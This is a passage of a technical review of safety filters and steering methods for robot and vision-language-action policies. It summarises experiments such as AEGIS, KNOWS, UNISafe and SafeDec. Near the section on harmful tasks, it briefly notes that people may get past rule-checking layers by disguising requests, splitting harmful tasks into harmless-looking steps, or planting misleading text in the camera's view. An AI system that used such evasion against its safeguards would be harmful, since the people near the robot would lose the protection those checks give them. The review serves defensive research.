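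These comparisons assume that the recorded action is safer than the policy's own, which isn't always true. The policy's action may be just as safe, particularly late in training, and the paper accepts this as noise in the labels. The last term, which imitates the safe recordings, keeps that noise from ruining the policy. Without this term, reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps. A policy that only imitated safe recordings also fell short, exceeding the cost limit on 6 of the 12 simulated tasks.

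PREFINE stayed over the limit on only one task, driving a car in a circle, where the cost was 1.23 times the limit and the reward fell from 0.97 to 0.54. Over all 12 tasks, the average normalised reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, a loss of about a quarter, although Verma and colleagues describe the method as retaining expert-level performance. Its main advantage is speed. On one running task, fine-tuning took about 1.5 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than ten hours for two rival methods.

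The experiments used no physical robot. The recordings came from policies, some of them highly unsafe, that had learned by trial and error in simulation. A team with a real robot would need another source for its 20 unsafe recordings, perhaps past accidents or a simulator.

### Hazards that training did not include

A robot in a real home will meet dangers that its designers did not list. Zhang and colleagues tried to test how their constrained policy handles such dangers by having GPT-4, a language model, review recorded runs and propose new types of violation. They turned five of these into new costs, including hitting walls, getting stuck in doorways and making objects fall. The constrained policy had never trained on these costs, yet they totalled 0.53 per episode, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe.

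This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the original five costs covered at least 95% of the violations in each new category. A robot that had learned not to scrape along walls in corners would also score well on a separate count of wall collisions.

Other tests changed the surroundings instead of the hazards. In 81 types of scene that differed from the training houses, including hospitals, the constrained policy had an average cost of 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe. When the researchers gave the robot unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible, FLaRe kept colliding with things and had a cost of 71.7. The constrained policy explored for a while, often stopped, and had a cost of 2.2. The robot's caution towards familiar hazards therefore carried over to new places and to tasks it had almost no chance of completing.

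Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing unfamiliar hazards when they repeated the constrained training in single rooms without the five hazardous situations, then tested the policy on finding objects in the full benchmark. Its cost was 5.0, against 1.9 for the policy trained with the hazards and 12.4 for FLaRe. Its success rate was only 64.5%. Some caution seems to have transferred, but much less than training with the hazards provided. The single rooms were also simpler in other ways, so the missing hazards may explain only part of the difference.

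If a policy went through 200 randomly chosen houses without touching a stove, that would put an upper bound on how often it is likely to touch one in similar houses. The same runs couldn't be used to estimate how often it touches people, which none of the costs in these experiments measured.

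## Experiments with filters that correct actions

A safety filter can respond to a hazard that was absent from the policy's training data, provided the filter can detect it. To prevent collisions, the filter has to find the obstacle in the camera images, estimate its shape and keep that estimate up to date. Researchers have recently tested how well filters do this for VLA models, and how often the robot still finishes its task.

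### From a picture to an obstacle

AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues built, locates the obstacle once, before the arm starts to move. A vision-language model receives the task instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detection model then draws a box around that object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints give the 3D position of each visible point inside the box.

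Some of those points belong to the background or come from sensor errors. AEGIS therefore discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. A second ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 11 and 12 centimetres, represents the robot's hand.

To measure the gap between the two ellipsoids, AEGIS places a plane against the hand's ellipsoid and calculates how far beyond the plane the obstacle lies. If the whole obstacle is on the far side, the ellipsoids cannot overlap. The largest such distance over all possible planes is the true gap. AEGIS uses this distance in a CBF with α set to 10 per second, as in the earlier example of a hand approaching a glass.

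Hu and colleagues prove that the hand never hits the obstacle if the model names the right object, the two ellipsoids fully enclose the hand and the obstacle, and the ellipsoids start apart. The clean-up step can break the second condition. For example, if it discards the points on a jug's handle, the ellipsoid may not enclose the handle. The proof does not cover the rest of the arm or any other object on the table.

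### AEGIS on SafeLIBERO

In the standard LIBERO tabletop tasks, the arm rarely comes close to anything it shouldn't touch. Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 of the tasks, either near the target object or directly in the arm's path, which produced 32 scenarios. They ran each scenario 50 times with different object positions, for 1,600 episodes, using the VLA model π0.5 with and without AEGIS.

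The table gives the results when the arm could both move and turn its hand. The Spatial, Object and Goal groups vary the layout, the objects and the goal respectively, and the Long group contains tasks with several stages.

| Task group | Collision avoidance, no filter | Collision avoidance, AEGIS | Task success, no filter | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
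| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The paper does not give a safe success rate, but these figures imply that it was at most 17.1% without AEGIS and at least 36.4% with it, so the filter at least doubled the rate.

Task success rose in three of the four groups because collisions had been causing failures. The unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid or blocked the object it was supposed to pick up.

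The correction step took 0.356 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the time the policy took. This excludes the time spent naming and locating the obstacle, which AEGIS does only at the start.

### Why the filtered arm still collides and fails

AEGIS still had collisions in 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these mainly to perception errors. Sometimes the vision-language model identified the wrong object, the detector got an object's position wrong, or the clean-up step made an object look smaller than it was. The forearm and elbow could also hit things, because the filter limits only the movement of the hand.

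The AEGIS paper attributes many of the failed tasks to distribution shift caused by the filter. To clear an obstacle, AEGIS may push the hand higher than it went in almost any demonstration. The policy then has to act on an unfamiliar view, and it may behave erratically and never return to the task. This is more likely to happen during a long task, which may be why success on the Long group fell by 8 percentage points.

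When the hand could move but not turn, AEGIS raised success on long tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%. It made this gain because the unfiltered policy was much weaker under this restriction, not because the filter worked better, since success with the filter was slightly below the 46.3% in the table.

Hu and colleagues suggest adding training data from the states that the filter creates. This would probably help, but it would mean retraining the policy, which AEGIS was designed to avoid.

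The paper also tests AEGIS on a real Franka arm, with two tasks and two obstacle arrangements for each. The unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them, but the paper gives no counts.

### Obstacles that move

If someone moves an obstacle during a task, its starting position is of little use. Running a large vision-language model at every step would be too slow, so in *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the information inside the policy. VLA models contain attention heads, components that determine how much each part of the image contributes to a calculation. In π0.5, they found a head that consistently gives the most weight to the object the arm is about to approach.

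The filter, KNOWS, uses this head to identify the current target and treats every other object as an obstacle. A smaller vision model tracks the objects and updates their positions at each step, while their estimated shapes stay fixed. If two objects receive similar attention, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle, including the target. This caution could prevent the arm from grasping anything until one object clearly receives the most attention.

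Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Each obstacle travelled in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. They compared KNOWS with a simpler filter that received the obstacle's true shape and position at the start but never updated them. This filter represented AEGIS without its perception errors. The table shows averages over the four task groups.

| | No filter | Obstacle fixed at start | KNOWS |
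|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles: collisions | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Static obstacles: safe success | 15.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Moving obstacles: collisions | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| Moving obstacles: safe success | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

With moving obstacles, the outdated estimate was almost useless, and KNOWS more than doubled the safe success rate. But on long tasks with static obstacles, KNOWS had collisions in 42.5% of episodes, compared with 23% for the simpler filter. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the attention head using just four episodes, all from the Spatial group.

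Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, but tracking the objects and computing the correction bring the total to 49.3 milliseconds. At 20 actions a second, this leaves less than a millisecond to spare, even with the policy running on a separate graphics processor. KNOWS protects only the hand, and Park and colleagues saw occasional collisions with the elbow and upper arm.

### Protecting the wrist and forearm

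*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended AEGIS to more of the arm. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds a constraint to the same optimisation problem. To follow a moving hazard, the filter tracks a set of image points on it and updates the hazard's position every five steps. This takes about 3 milliseconds on a laptop processor, far less than detecting the hazard again. The method assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and does not turn much.

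The simulated tests covered a stationary hazard and five patterns of movement, with 624 episodes for each. A collision meant that the robot disturbed the hazard by more than 1 millimetre, even if the arm did not touch it directly. One of the comparisons was AEGIS, adapted to the same setup.

| Filter | Collisions | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS, adapted | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
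| Multi-link filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The multi-link filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but the difference in safe success was not statistically significant. A separate test on static SafeLIBERO helps explain this. With the same perception system, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the hand reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. Only 1.3 points of that 6.1-percentage-point reduction were safe successes. In the other 4.8, the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish the task.

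The remaining collisions were milder. In static scenes, an arm with multi-link protection typically pushed the hazard about 3 centimetres when they collided, compared with about 15 centimetres for the unfiltered arm.

Agarwal also measured how many of the remaining collisions came from perception errors. When the filter received the hazard's exact shape and position in static scenes, collisions fell from 25.2% to 14.4%. More than half of them would therefore have happened even with better cameras and detectors. The filter uses the command sent to the hand to predict how the wrist and forearm will move, but the arm's controller can choose different joint movements. The filter also doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm.

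When no action satisfies all five constraints, the multi-link filter carries out the policy's original action. KNOWS makes an emergency stop instead. Stopping is usually safer, but it does not help if the obstacle is moving towards the arm.

An average collision rate can also hide a consistent error in naming the hazard. In six of the 624 episodes of one test, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded a different object and left the real hazard unprotected. These errors had no visible effect on the overall collision rate.

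On a real SO-101 arm, a person carried a bottle or box across the arm's path during four placement tasks. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It finished the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. The difference in contacts is unlikely to be due to chance, although the person could not move the hazard exactly the same way each time.

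### When people mark the obstacles

A robot in a fixed workplace may not need to find every obstacle itself. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), Tölle, Gruner and colleagues drew boxes around the obstacles in camera images and used depth data to position the boxes in 3D space. Their safety layer, ATACOM, covers critical parts of the arm with spheres. It calculates which directions of movement keep the spheres outside the boxes and the joints within their limits, then converts the policy's action into a movement along those directions.

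The policy was π0, a predecessor of π0.5, fine-tuned on 300 demonstrations. A real Franka arm had to pick up fruit and balls and put them in a box, with more obstacles in the harder tasks. Tölle and colleagues report that every trajectory with ATACOM was safe. Without it, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles while completing the task.

ATACOM raised the success rate in the easiest task because it stopped the gripper from hitting the table, which left the gripper better aligned with the fruit. The success rate fell slightly in the two harder tasks. The average time for a successful run rose from 23 to 25 seconds, mostly because of one task, where it rose from 23 to 30 seconds.

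ATACOM also accounts for some changes between policy updates. The policy might produce an action 15 times a second, while the layer recalculates the permitted directions 60 times a second from the current joint positions. These recalculations account only for the robot's own movement, because the boxes stay where the researchers drew them.

### Predicting spills and falls

Geometry is little help in keeping a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets, because the arm has to touch the bag, and whether the sweets fall out depends on the grip, the speed and the way the bag folds. Nakamura and colleagues built their Skittles filter around a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of an action. The model compresses each camera image into a set of numbers called a latent state, then predicts the next latent state for any proposed action.

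They built this latent safety filter in three stages:

1. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of a real arm and the bag. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag safely in 150 and spilled sweets in another 150.
2. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier to recognise spills from the latent state. Its output takes the place of the distance to an obstacle.
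3. They ran reachability analysis inside the world model, using reinforcement learning. This produced a safety value for each latent state and a fallback policy that tries to avoid a spill.

The third stage needed no further spills on the real table because the robot practised only on predicted outcomes. While the arm is running, the fallback policy takes over if the safety value of the next predicted state is too low.

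The researchers first tested the method on a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, by which point a block had fallen.

Over 50 starting positions, the unfiltered policy knocked over a red block in 36% of runs. The latent filter reduced this to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block safely in all the other runs. A filter that estimated the probability of failure was much harder to tune. With a risk threshold of 0.1, 28% of runs ended in failure and 4% were left unfinished. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced failures only to 22% and left 70% of runs unfinished.

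For the Skittles trials, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy. In the demonstrations, people lifted the bag by its closed end, but the bag was sealed inside, so nothing fell out and the policy never learned that this grip could spill the sweets. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. These counts exclude runs in which the arm failed to grasp the bag, so they do not measure the filter's full effect on the task.

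The same filter hardly affected a policy trained on good demonstrations, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it. The filter also worked when a person controlled the arm remotely. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed side-to-side movements and did not interfere with a grip on the open end.

### How a mistaken world model misleads the filter

A latent filter can prevent only the failures its world model predicts. Nakamura and colleagues tested theirs on new bags by replaying a recorded movement known to cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. With the classic M&M's, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. The image encoder probably represented the new bags as similar to the old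 one, and the world model predicted that they would also move like it.

Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. One car simulation used a world model trained only on driving straight ahead and turning left. The filter classed states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

False confidence is more dangerous. In another car simulation, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy left one forbidden area out of the training data (*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, 2025). The world model predicted that a car driving into that area would suddenly appear somewhere safe, so the filter would have approved the action. The predicted state looked normal, so checking that state alone would not have revealed the error.

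Their solution, UNISafe, measures how reliable each prediction is. Several small networks predict the next latent state from the same state and action. They tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement u provides an estimate of uncertainty. UNISafe treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure by replacing the classifier's margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

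where z is the latent state, ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant. The margin becomes negative if the model predicts a known failure or if u is above ε. Reachability analysis then finds actions that avoid both, so the robot can turn back before it reaches a situation that the model does not understand.

Seo and colleagues set ε using recordings held out from training. For the block task described below, this ensures with at least 95% probability that u stays below ε in at least 95% of the steps in a new recording of the same kind. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that u will rise in unfamiliar ones.

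In the simulated block task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The results come from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

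UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary latent filter, but it intervened about five times as often. A filter using a cruder measure of uncertainty, which does not separate a lack of training data from the randomness of the task, had slightly fewer failures. However, its safe success rate was lower than with no filter.

The team then tested the filters on a real Jenga tower, using 720 recordings for training, 90 of which ended in failure. They replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. It fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Since a replayed sequence cannot adapt to the filter's corrections, the test does not measure how often a robot with UNISafe could finish a game. The block arrangement also barely varied.

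UNISafe can also detect when its own fallback policy is unreliable. If the fallback action leads to a prediction with high uncertainty, the robot stops and asks for human help. In demonstrations, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. UNISafe can still miss an error if all its networks make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in situations the model classes as familiar.

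### Changing the hazard at run time

The filters for Skittles and Jenga each learned to prevent one kind of failure, but a household robot may need to keep crumbs away from a laptop one day and from a plate of food the next. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trained a filter that lets the user specify the constraint with an image of the outcome to avoid. The filter then keeps the scene from becoming too similar to that image.

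Ordinary image similarity does not work well for measuring how close a robot is to a forbidden outcome, because two pictures can look alike for reasons unrelated to safety. The researchers therefore trained a small network to judge similarity by the positions of the objects. They then trained the filter inside a world model, using images from the training data as examples of outcomes to avoid. A similarity threshold sets how close the robot may come to the forbidden outcome, and engineers can change it without retraining the filter.

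In a car simulation, the fallback policy avoided the forbidden area from 92.4% of the starting states where avoiding it was possible. A latent filter trained for one fixed area did so from 90.8%, so the flexibility to handle different areas did not reduce safety here. Without the network that measures similarity, the rate fell to 83.6%, and the filter classified almost half of the unsafe states as safe.

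Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter on a real Franka arm that swept chocolates on a table with a brush. They recorded 30 sweeps that took the chocolates close to various forbidden places, then replayed them with the filter on. In less than 2% of measurements, the chocolates were closer to the forbidden place than the limit allowed. Several of the 30 runs could still have included a brief violation, because this figure is a share of measurements, not of runs.

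They also compared AnySafe with three fixed latent filters, each trained for a different part of the table. When the forbidden place lay between two of those parts, only AnySafe recognised the danger. However, the picture has to resemble images from the world model's training data. The similarity network had also learned only about object positions, so a picture of a cracked plate would not have made the robot handle plates gently.

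### Harmful tasks without a collision

A robot can also cause harm without hitting anything, for example if someone tells it to put a metal tin in a microwave or pour bleach into a drinking bottle. SafeLIBERO would count either task as a safe success if the arm touched no obstacle. AEGIS would not intervene, because its vision-language model reads the instruction but can only name an obstacle and has no way to refuse a task.

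A motion filter can prevent the hazards of this kind that depend on how the robot moves. For example, a rule might forbid carrying a full cup over a laptop, even with plenty of space between them. The filter could then treat the air above the laptop as an obstacle whenever the cup is full. Park and colleagues cite work by Brunke and colleagues that enforces such constraints with CBFs. Tölle and colleagues suggest that a large language model's common-sense knowledge could help generate constraints, but did not test this.

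Correcting a robot's movements does not help if the task itself is harmful. A rule-checking layer instead examines the instruction or plan before the robot moves, and can refuse it, remove a step or ask a person. Engineers can write the rules in ordinary language for a language model to interpret, or in temporal logic, as with the shields described earlier.

A language model can apply a broad rule to cases that nobody listed, but it may get them wrong. A logic checker applies its rules exactly, but only to the description of the scene it receives, so a rule against heating metal has no effect if the vision system has labelled a metal tin as cardboard.

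VLA models make this kind of checking harder because many of them output only movements, with no plan in words. The layer can check the instruction and the scene against its rules, but it cannot tell what the policy is about to do. If the policy responds to a harmless instruction by wrongly picking up the bleach, a check on the instruction alone will not catch the mistake.

People may also try to get round the rules by disguising the purpose of a request, dividing a harmful task into steps that look harmless separately, or placing misleading text where the camera will see it. A layer that checks each instruction in isolation is especially vulnerable to divided tasks, so it needs a record of what the robot has already done.

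A motion filter that uses only measured positions can still prevent collisions after such an attack. But AEGIS uses the instruction to decide which object to avoid, so misleading wording could both get a harmful task past the rules and make the filter avoid the wrong object.

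## Experiments with steering inside the policy

A filter that changes the finished action can put a robot in states that never occurred during its policy's training. Other methods intervene while the policy is still generating the action, so that the policy's learned skills also shape the correction. Most tests of these methods have used simulated robots, and some measured only whether the robot finished its task.

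### Editing activations in a drone policy

The drone policy that Das and colleagues edited receives the drone's own motion and goal, the relative positions and speeds of its two nearest neighbours, and a small grid of distances to nearby obstacles. The network encodes these inputs as 30 activations, some for the drone itself and others for its surroundings. Later layers turn the activations into thrust commands for the four rotors.

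To train the classifier, the researchers ran the policy in simulation and recorded these activations at every step. They labelled a step unsafe if a collision followed within 250 steps, or 2.5 seconds at the real drones' rate of 100 steps a second. The classifier was right about 98% of the time.

The editing network takes three successive activation lists and predicts the list ten steps later. It learned only from recordings of drones approaching a collision, so it always predicts activations that lead up to a crash. When the classifier flags three steps in a row, this prediction replaces the current activations.

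Replacing a dangerous activation with one from even closer to a crash makes the drone turn earlier, because the later layers learned in training to steer away from nearby obstacles. If the drone is flying at 2 metres a second, ten steps take it 20 centimetres forwards, so the policy responds to an obstacle 1 metre away roughly as if it were 80 centimetres away.

Das and colleagues tested the method with eight simulated drones in a 10-metre cube containing fixed obstacles. They chose 2,600 starting configurations in which the original policy had at least one collision, and turned off the simulator's random noise so that each run would repeat exactly. The success rate is the share of drones that reached their goal without a collision.

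| Edit to the activations | Collisions | Collision-free runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Predicted pre-collision activations | 583 | 2,175 | 0.64 |
| Most similar recorded pre-collision activations | 2,678 | 1,307 | 0.61 |
| Adjusting single features linked to danger | 2,896 | 1,320 | 0.62 |
| Compressing and reconstructing (UMAP) | 3,766 | 491 | 0.59 |

Replacing the activations with ones recorded in past crashes also halved collisions, which supports the explanation that exaggerated danger makes the drones turn earlier.

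The choice of configurations favours every edit in the table because the original policy crashed in all of them. Almost any disturbance would prevent some crashes, and even compressing and reconstructing the activations gave 491 collision-free runs. The prediction method did far better, and collisions also fell substantially when the researchers restored the random noise. They did not publish collision counts for configurations that were already safe, but report that the edit rarely activates there and leaves performance effectively unchanged.

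Safety improved much more than task completion. Of the 20,800 individual flights in the 2,600 runs, 36% did not succeed. The 583 collisions can account for only a small part of these failures, so most of the drones that failed must have hit nothing but never reached their goal.

### How an edit can cause crashes

The successful version edits only the activations for neighbours and obstacles. When Das and colleagues replaced the whole list of activations, including those for the drone's own motion, collisions rose to 67,951, about 12 times as many as with no edit, and only 128 runs were collision-free. The later layers, which stabilise each drone, were receiving false information about how it was moving. Editing a later layer, where the different kinds of information have already mixed, was even worse.

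Predicting too far ahead also caused crashes. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of ten resulted in 60,547 collisions, probably because the predicted activations no longer resembled any that the later layers could use. The method doesn't check that an edit is safe, so engineers would have to find workable settings by testing. Das and colleagues appear to have chosen their settings on the same 2,600 configurations, so the figure of 583 may be slightly optimistic.

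The edited policy was also tested on Crazyflies, small drones with very limited onboard computers. The classifier and editing network together have fewer than 10,000 weights and add less than 1 millisecond per step. In one test, four drones had to cross a room with cylindrical obstacles. One hit an obstacle without editing, and all four reached their goals with editing. In a harder test, with drones approaching from four sides, three of the four crashed without editing and none crashed with it.

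These flights show that an edit trained in simulation can prevent a real drone from crashing. The paper presents them as examples and doesn't give the number of trials, so the edit's success rate is unknown. The drones also had the obstacles' positions in advance, so the flights did not test obstacle detection.

### How a policy turns noise into an action

Many recent robot policies, including the VLA model π0.5, generate each chunk of actions from random numbers. A diffusion policy starts with a chunk of pure noise. Its network estimates the noise, and the policy removes part of it. After up to 100 repetitions, the chunk describes a usable movement.

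A flow policy uses a network that outputs a velocity v, the direction and rate at which each number in the chunk should change. With N steps, each update is

A ← A + v(A, o)/N

where A is the partly formed chunk and o is the observation. Suppose one number in the chunk starts at 0.8 and the demonstrations all have 0.3 in this situation. The velocity is −0.5, so each of ten steps lowers the number by 0.05 until it reaches 0.3.

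The starting noise matters when demonstrators did the same task in different ways. If half of them moved the bowl to the left of the glass and half to the right, the starting noise determines which of the two movements the policy generates. An engineer can therefore steer the policy by choosing the noise or by correcting the chunk while it is being generated.

### Choosing the starting noise

Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, search for noise that leads a frozen policy to a safe movement. Their method, INSPO, uses policies that turn noise into actions in a single step, which makes it quick to test new noise. Each time the robot needs new actions, INSPO does the following:

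1. It takes 8 to 32 noise samples and computes the action chunk that each one produces.
2. It predicts the robot's path for each chunk and measures how far the path violates the constraints.
3. It calculates which small change to each noise sample would reduce the violation, and makes that change.
4. It repeats this until at least one sample gives safe actions for the next few steps, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

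If several samples are safe, INSPO picks the one that has changed least. It also penalises unusual noise, because the policy may produce useless actions from noise unlike any in its training. For a sample x containing n random numbers, the penalty is proportional to (‖x‖²/n − 1)², which is close to zero for typical noise.

Chen and colleagues tested INSPO on a simulated arm that had to carry a can upright past a moving obstacle, and on ten LIBERO tabletop tasks with an obstacle crossing the arm's usual path. Each safe success rate is the share of 50 runs that completed the task without violating any constraint.

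| Method | Can: safe success | Can: time per decision | LIBERO: safe success | LIBERO: time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy, no steering | 6% | 0.01 s | 8% | 0.12 s |
| Best of 32 random samples | 12% | 0.01 s | 6% | 0.15 s |
| Direct correction of the finished chunk | 90% | 0.02 s | 60% | 2.22 s |
| INSPO, 32 samples | 90% | 0.04 s | 82% | 0.48 s |

The one-step policies could produce safe movements, but so rarely that drawing 32 random samples hardly helped. INSPO found safe movements by searching. On the can task, correcting the finished chunk directly was as successful as INSPO, but it violated a constraint in 8% of runs, while INSPO never did. On the LIBERO tasks, direct correction was slower and less successful than INSPO. In one recorded run, it avoided the obstacle but moved the arm into an unfamiliar state, and the task was never finished.

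In the LIBERO results above, the obstacle did not appear in the policy's camera images. With the obstacle added to the images, INSPO's safe success rate was again 82%. The optimiser still evaluated the constraints separately, so a robot using this method would need another system to locate obstacles.

When a real Franka arm had to lift a block past an obstacle, INSPO succeeded in eight of ten trials, compared with four when choosing the best of several random samples and two with the unsteered policy. The improvement over the unsteered policy is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten trials are too few to show that INSPO is better than random sampling. INSPO's other two trials ended in collisions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the arm may not follow the plan exactly, even when every planned position is safe.

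### Correcting the movement while it forms

*PPGuide* pushes partly formed actions away from predicted failure. It learns what to avoid from recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures. One model learns to predict each run's outcome and assigns a weight to each moment. A second model guides the policy, using high-weight moments from failed runs as examples of what to avoid. Failure here means an unfinished task, so the method is not designed to prevent collisions.

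The strength of the push is hard to choose. Chen and colleagues used the can task to test a similar method that pushed a diffusion policy away from constraint violations during ten refinement steps. Safe success was 26% with a weak push, 60% with a push ten times stronger and 34% with one a hundred times stronger. Using 100 refinement steps raised the best result to 90%, but each decision took more than a second.

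Instead of choosing a fixed strength, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, calculate the smallest correction that makes the predicted path safe. The policy, π0.5, forms a chunk of ten actions in ten refinement steps. After each step, their method predicts where the hand would go and applies a control barrier function (CBF) condition to every position on the path:

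B_j ≥ (1 − γ)B_{j−1}

where B_j is the distance to the obstacle at position j, minus a 1-centimetre margin, and γ is 0.9. If B is 10 centimetres at one position, it must be at least 1 centimetre at the next. If the path breaks this condition, a solver changes the chunk as little as possible and the policy continues refining the result. When the seventh action would hit a bottle, for example, the correction can begin with the first action, and later refinement can adapt the rest of the movement.

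English and colleagues report these results on SafeLIBERO:

| Method | Collision avoidance | Task success | Task success, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| Correction during generation | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

Correcting the chunk early may explain little of the improvement in collision avoidance. English and colleagues took exact obstacle positions from the simulator. Their AEGIS and no-filter figures for long tasks match those Hu and colleagues published for a hand that could not turn, so the AEGIS figures may come from tests in which AEGIS had to find the obstacle in camera images. Park and colleagues' filter, described earlier, was given exact obstacle shapes and positions, and it avoided static obstacles in about 79% of episodes, close to the 82.8% here.

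The gain on long tasks is harder to explain that way, because AEGIS completed only 46.3% of them in Hu and colleagues' tests even when the hand could turn. This suggests that letting the policy adapt to each correction reduces the distribution shift that filters cause.

The averages imply a safe success rate of at least 64.4% for correction during generation and between 46.0% and 68.1% for AEGIS. Correction during generation therefore probably completed more tasks safely than AEGIS, but the ranges overlap, so these figures do not prove it. It took about 14% more time steps, and its constraints protect only the hand, not the rest of the arm.

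### Blocking unsafe action tokens

Some policies choose from a fixed list of actions, called tokens, much as a language model chooses its next word. The network gives each token a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Constrained decoding changes these scores before the policy chooses.

Constrained decoding comes from language models. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* gives the example of blocking any token that would break the rules of a data format. A robot's safety rules usually concern its position, so the decoder must also predict where each action would take the robot.

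In *SafeDec*, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) applied constrained decoding to the household navigation policies SPOC, FLaRe and PoliFormer. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, which can express requirements such as never entering a zone, or staying out of one zone until the robot has visited another. The logic gives each predicted path a robustness score ρ, which is positive when the path obeys the rule and negative when it doesn't.

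The strict version sets the score of any rule-breaking action to minus infinity, so its probability becomes zero. Suppose a policy gives "forwards" a probability of 70%, "left" 20% and "right" 10%, and moving forwards would enter a forbidden zone. After blocking, "left" rises to about 67% and "right" to about 33%.

The softer version adds βe^(αρ) to each score, where α and β control how strongly safety counts. If both are 1 and the robustness ρ is −1 for "forwards" and +1 for the turns, the probability of moving forwards falls from 70% to about 18%. The robot may still break the rule, but it can recover if the prediction was wrong.

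The table shows the results for a rule against entering certain zones, averaged over 200 simulated runs. The ordinary filter replaces a rule-breaking action with a preset one, such as turning on the spot.

| Method | SPOC: rule obeyed | SPOC: task success | FLaRe: rule obeyed | FLaRe: task success | PoliFormer: rule obeyed | PoliFormer: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 77.0% | 82.5% |
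| Ordinary filter | 100% | 72.0% | 100% | 78.5% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Strict decoding | 100% | 72.5% | 100% | 81.0% | 100% | 78.5% |
| Softer decoding | 93.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 83.5% |

Strict decoding was as safe as the ordinary filter, and its task success was 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher across this rule and two others. Using the policy's own probabilities to choose an alternative action therefore worked slightly better than substituting a preset one.

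Kapoor and colleagues prove that strict decoding obeys the rule if the robot moves as their simple model predicts. When they added random errors of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree per step, the robots broke the rules slightly more often. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) cautions that such guarantees depend on the constraint engineers encode. In these tests the decoder had the exact coordinates of the forbidden zones, so it did not have to recognise a hazard.

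The robots also moved in separate steps of about 20 centimetres and could turn on the spot, so a safe action was usually available. For a faster robot that needs several steps to brake, the decoder would have to block every action that leaves the safe set, as a run-time filter does.

### Safe actions that lead nowhere

An action can obey every rule and still leave the robot unable to finish its task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, derive an ideal rule for choosing actions that takes this into account. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing action a should be proportional to

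π(a) × Z(a)

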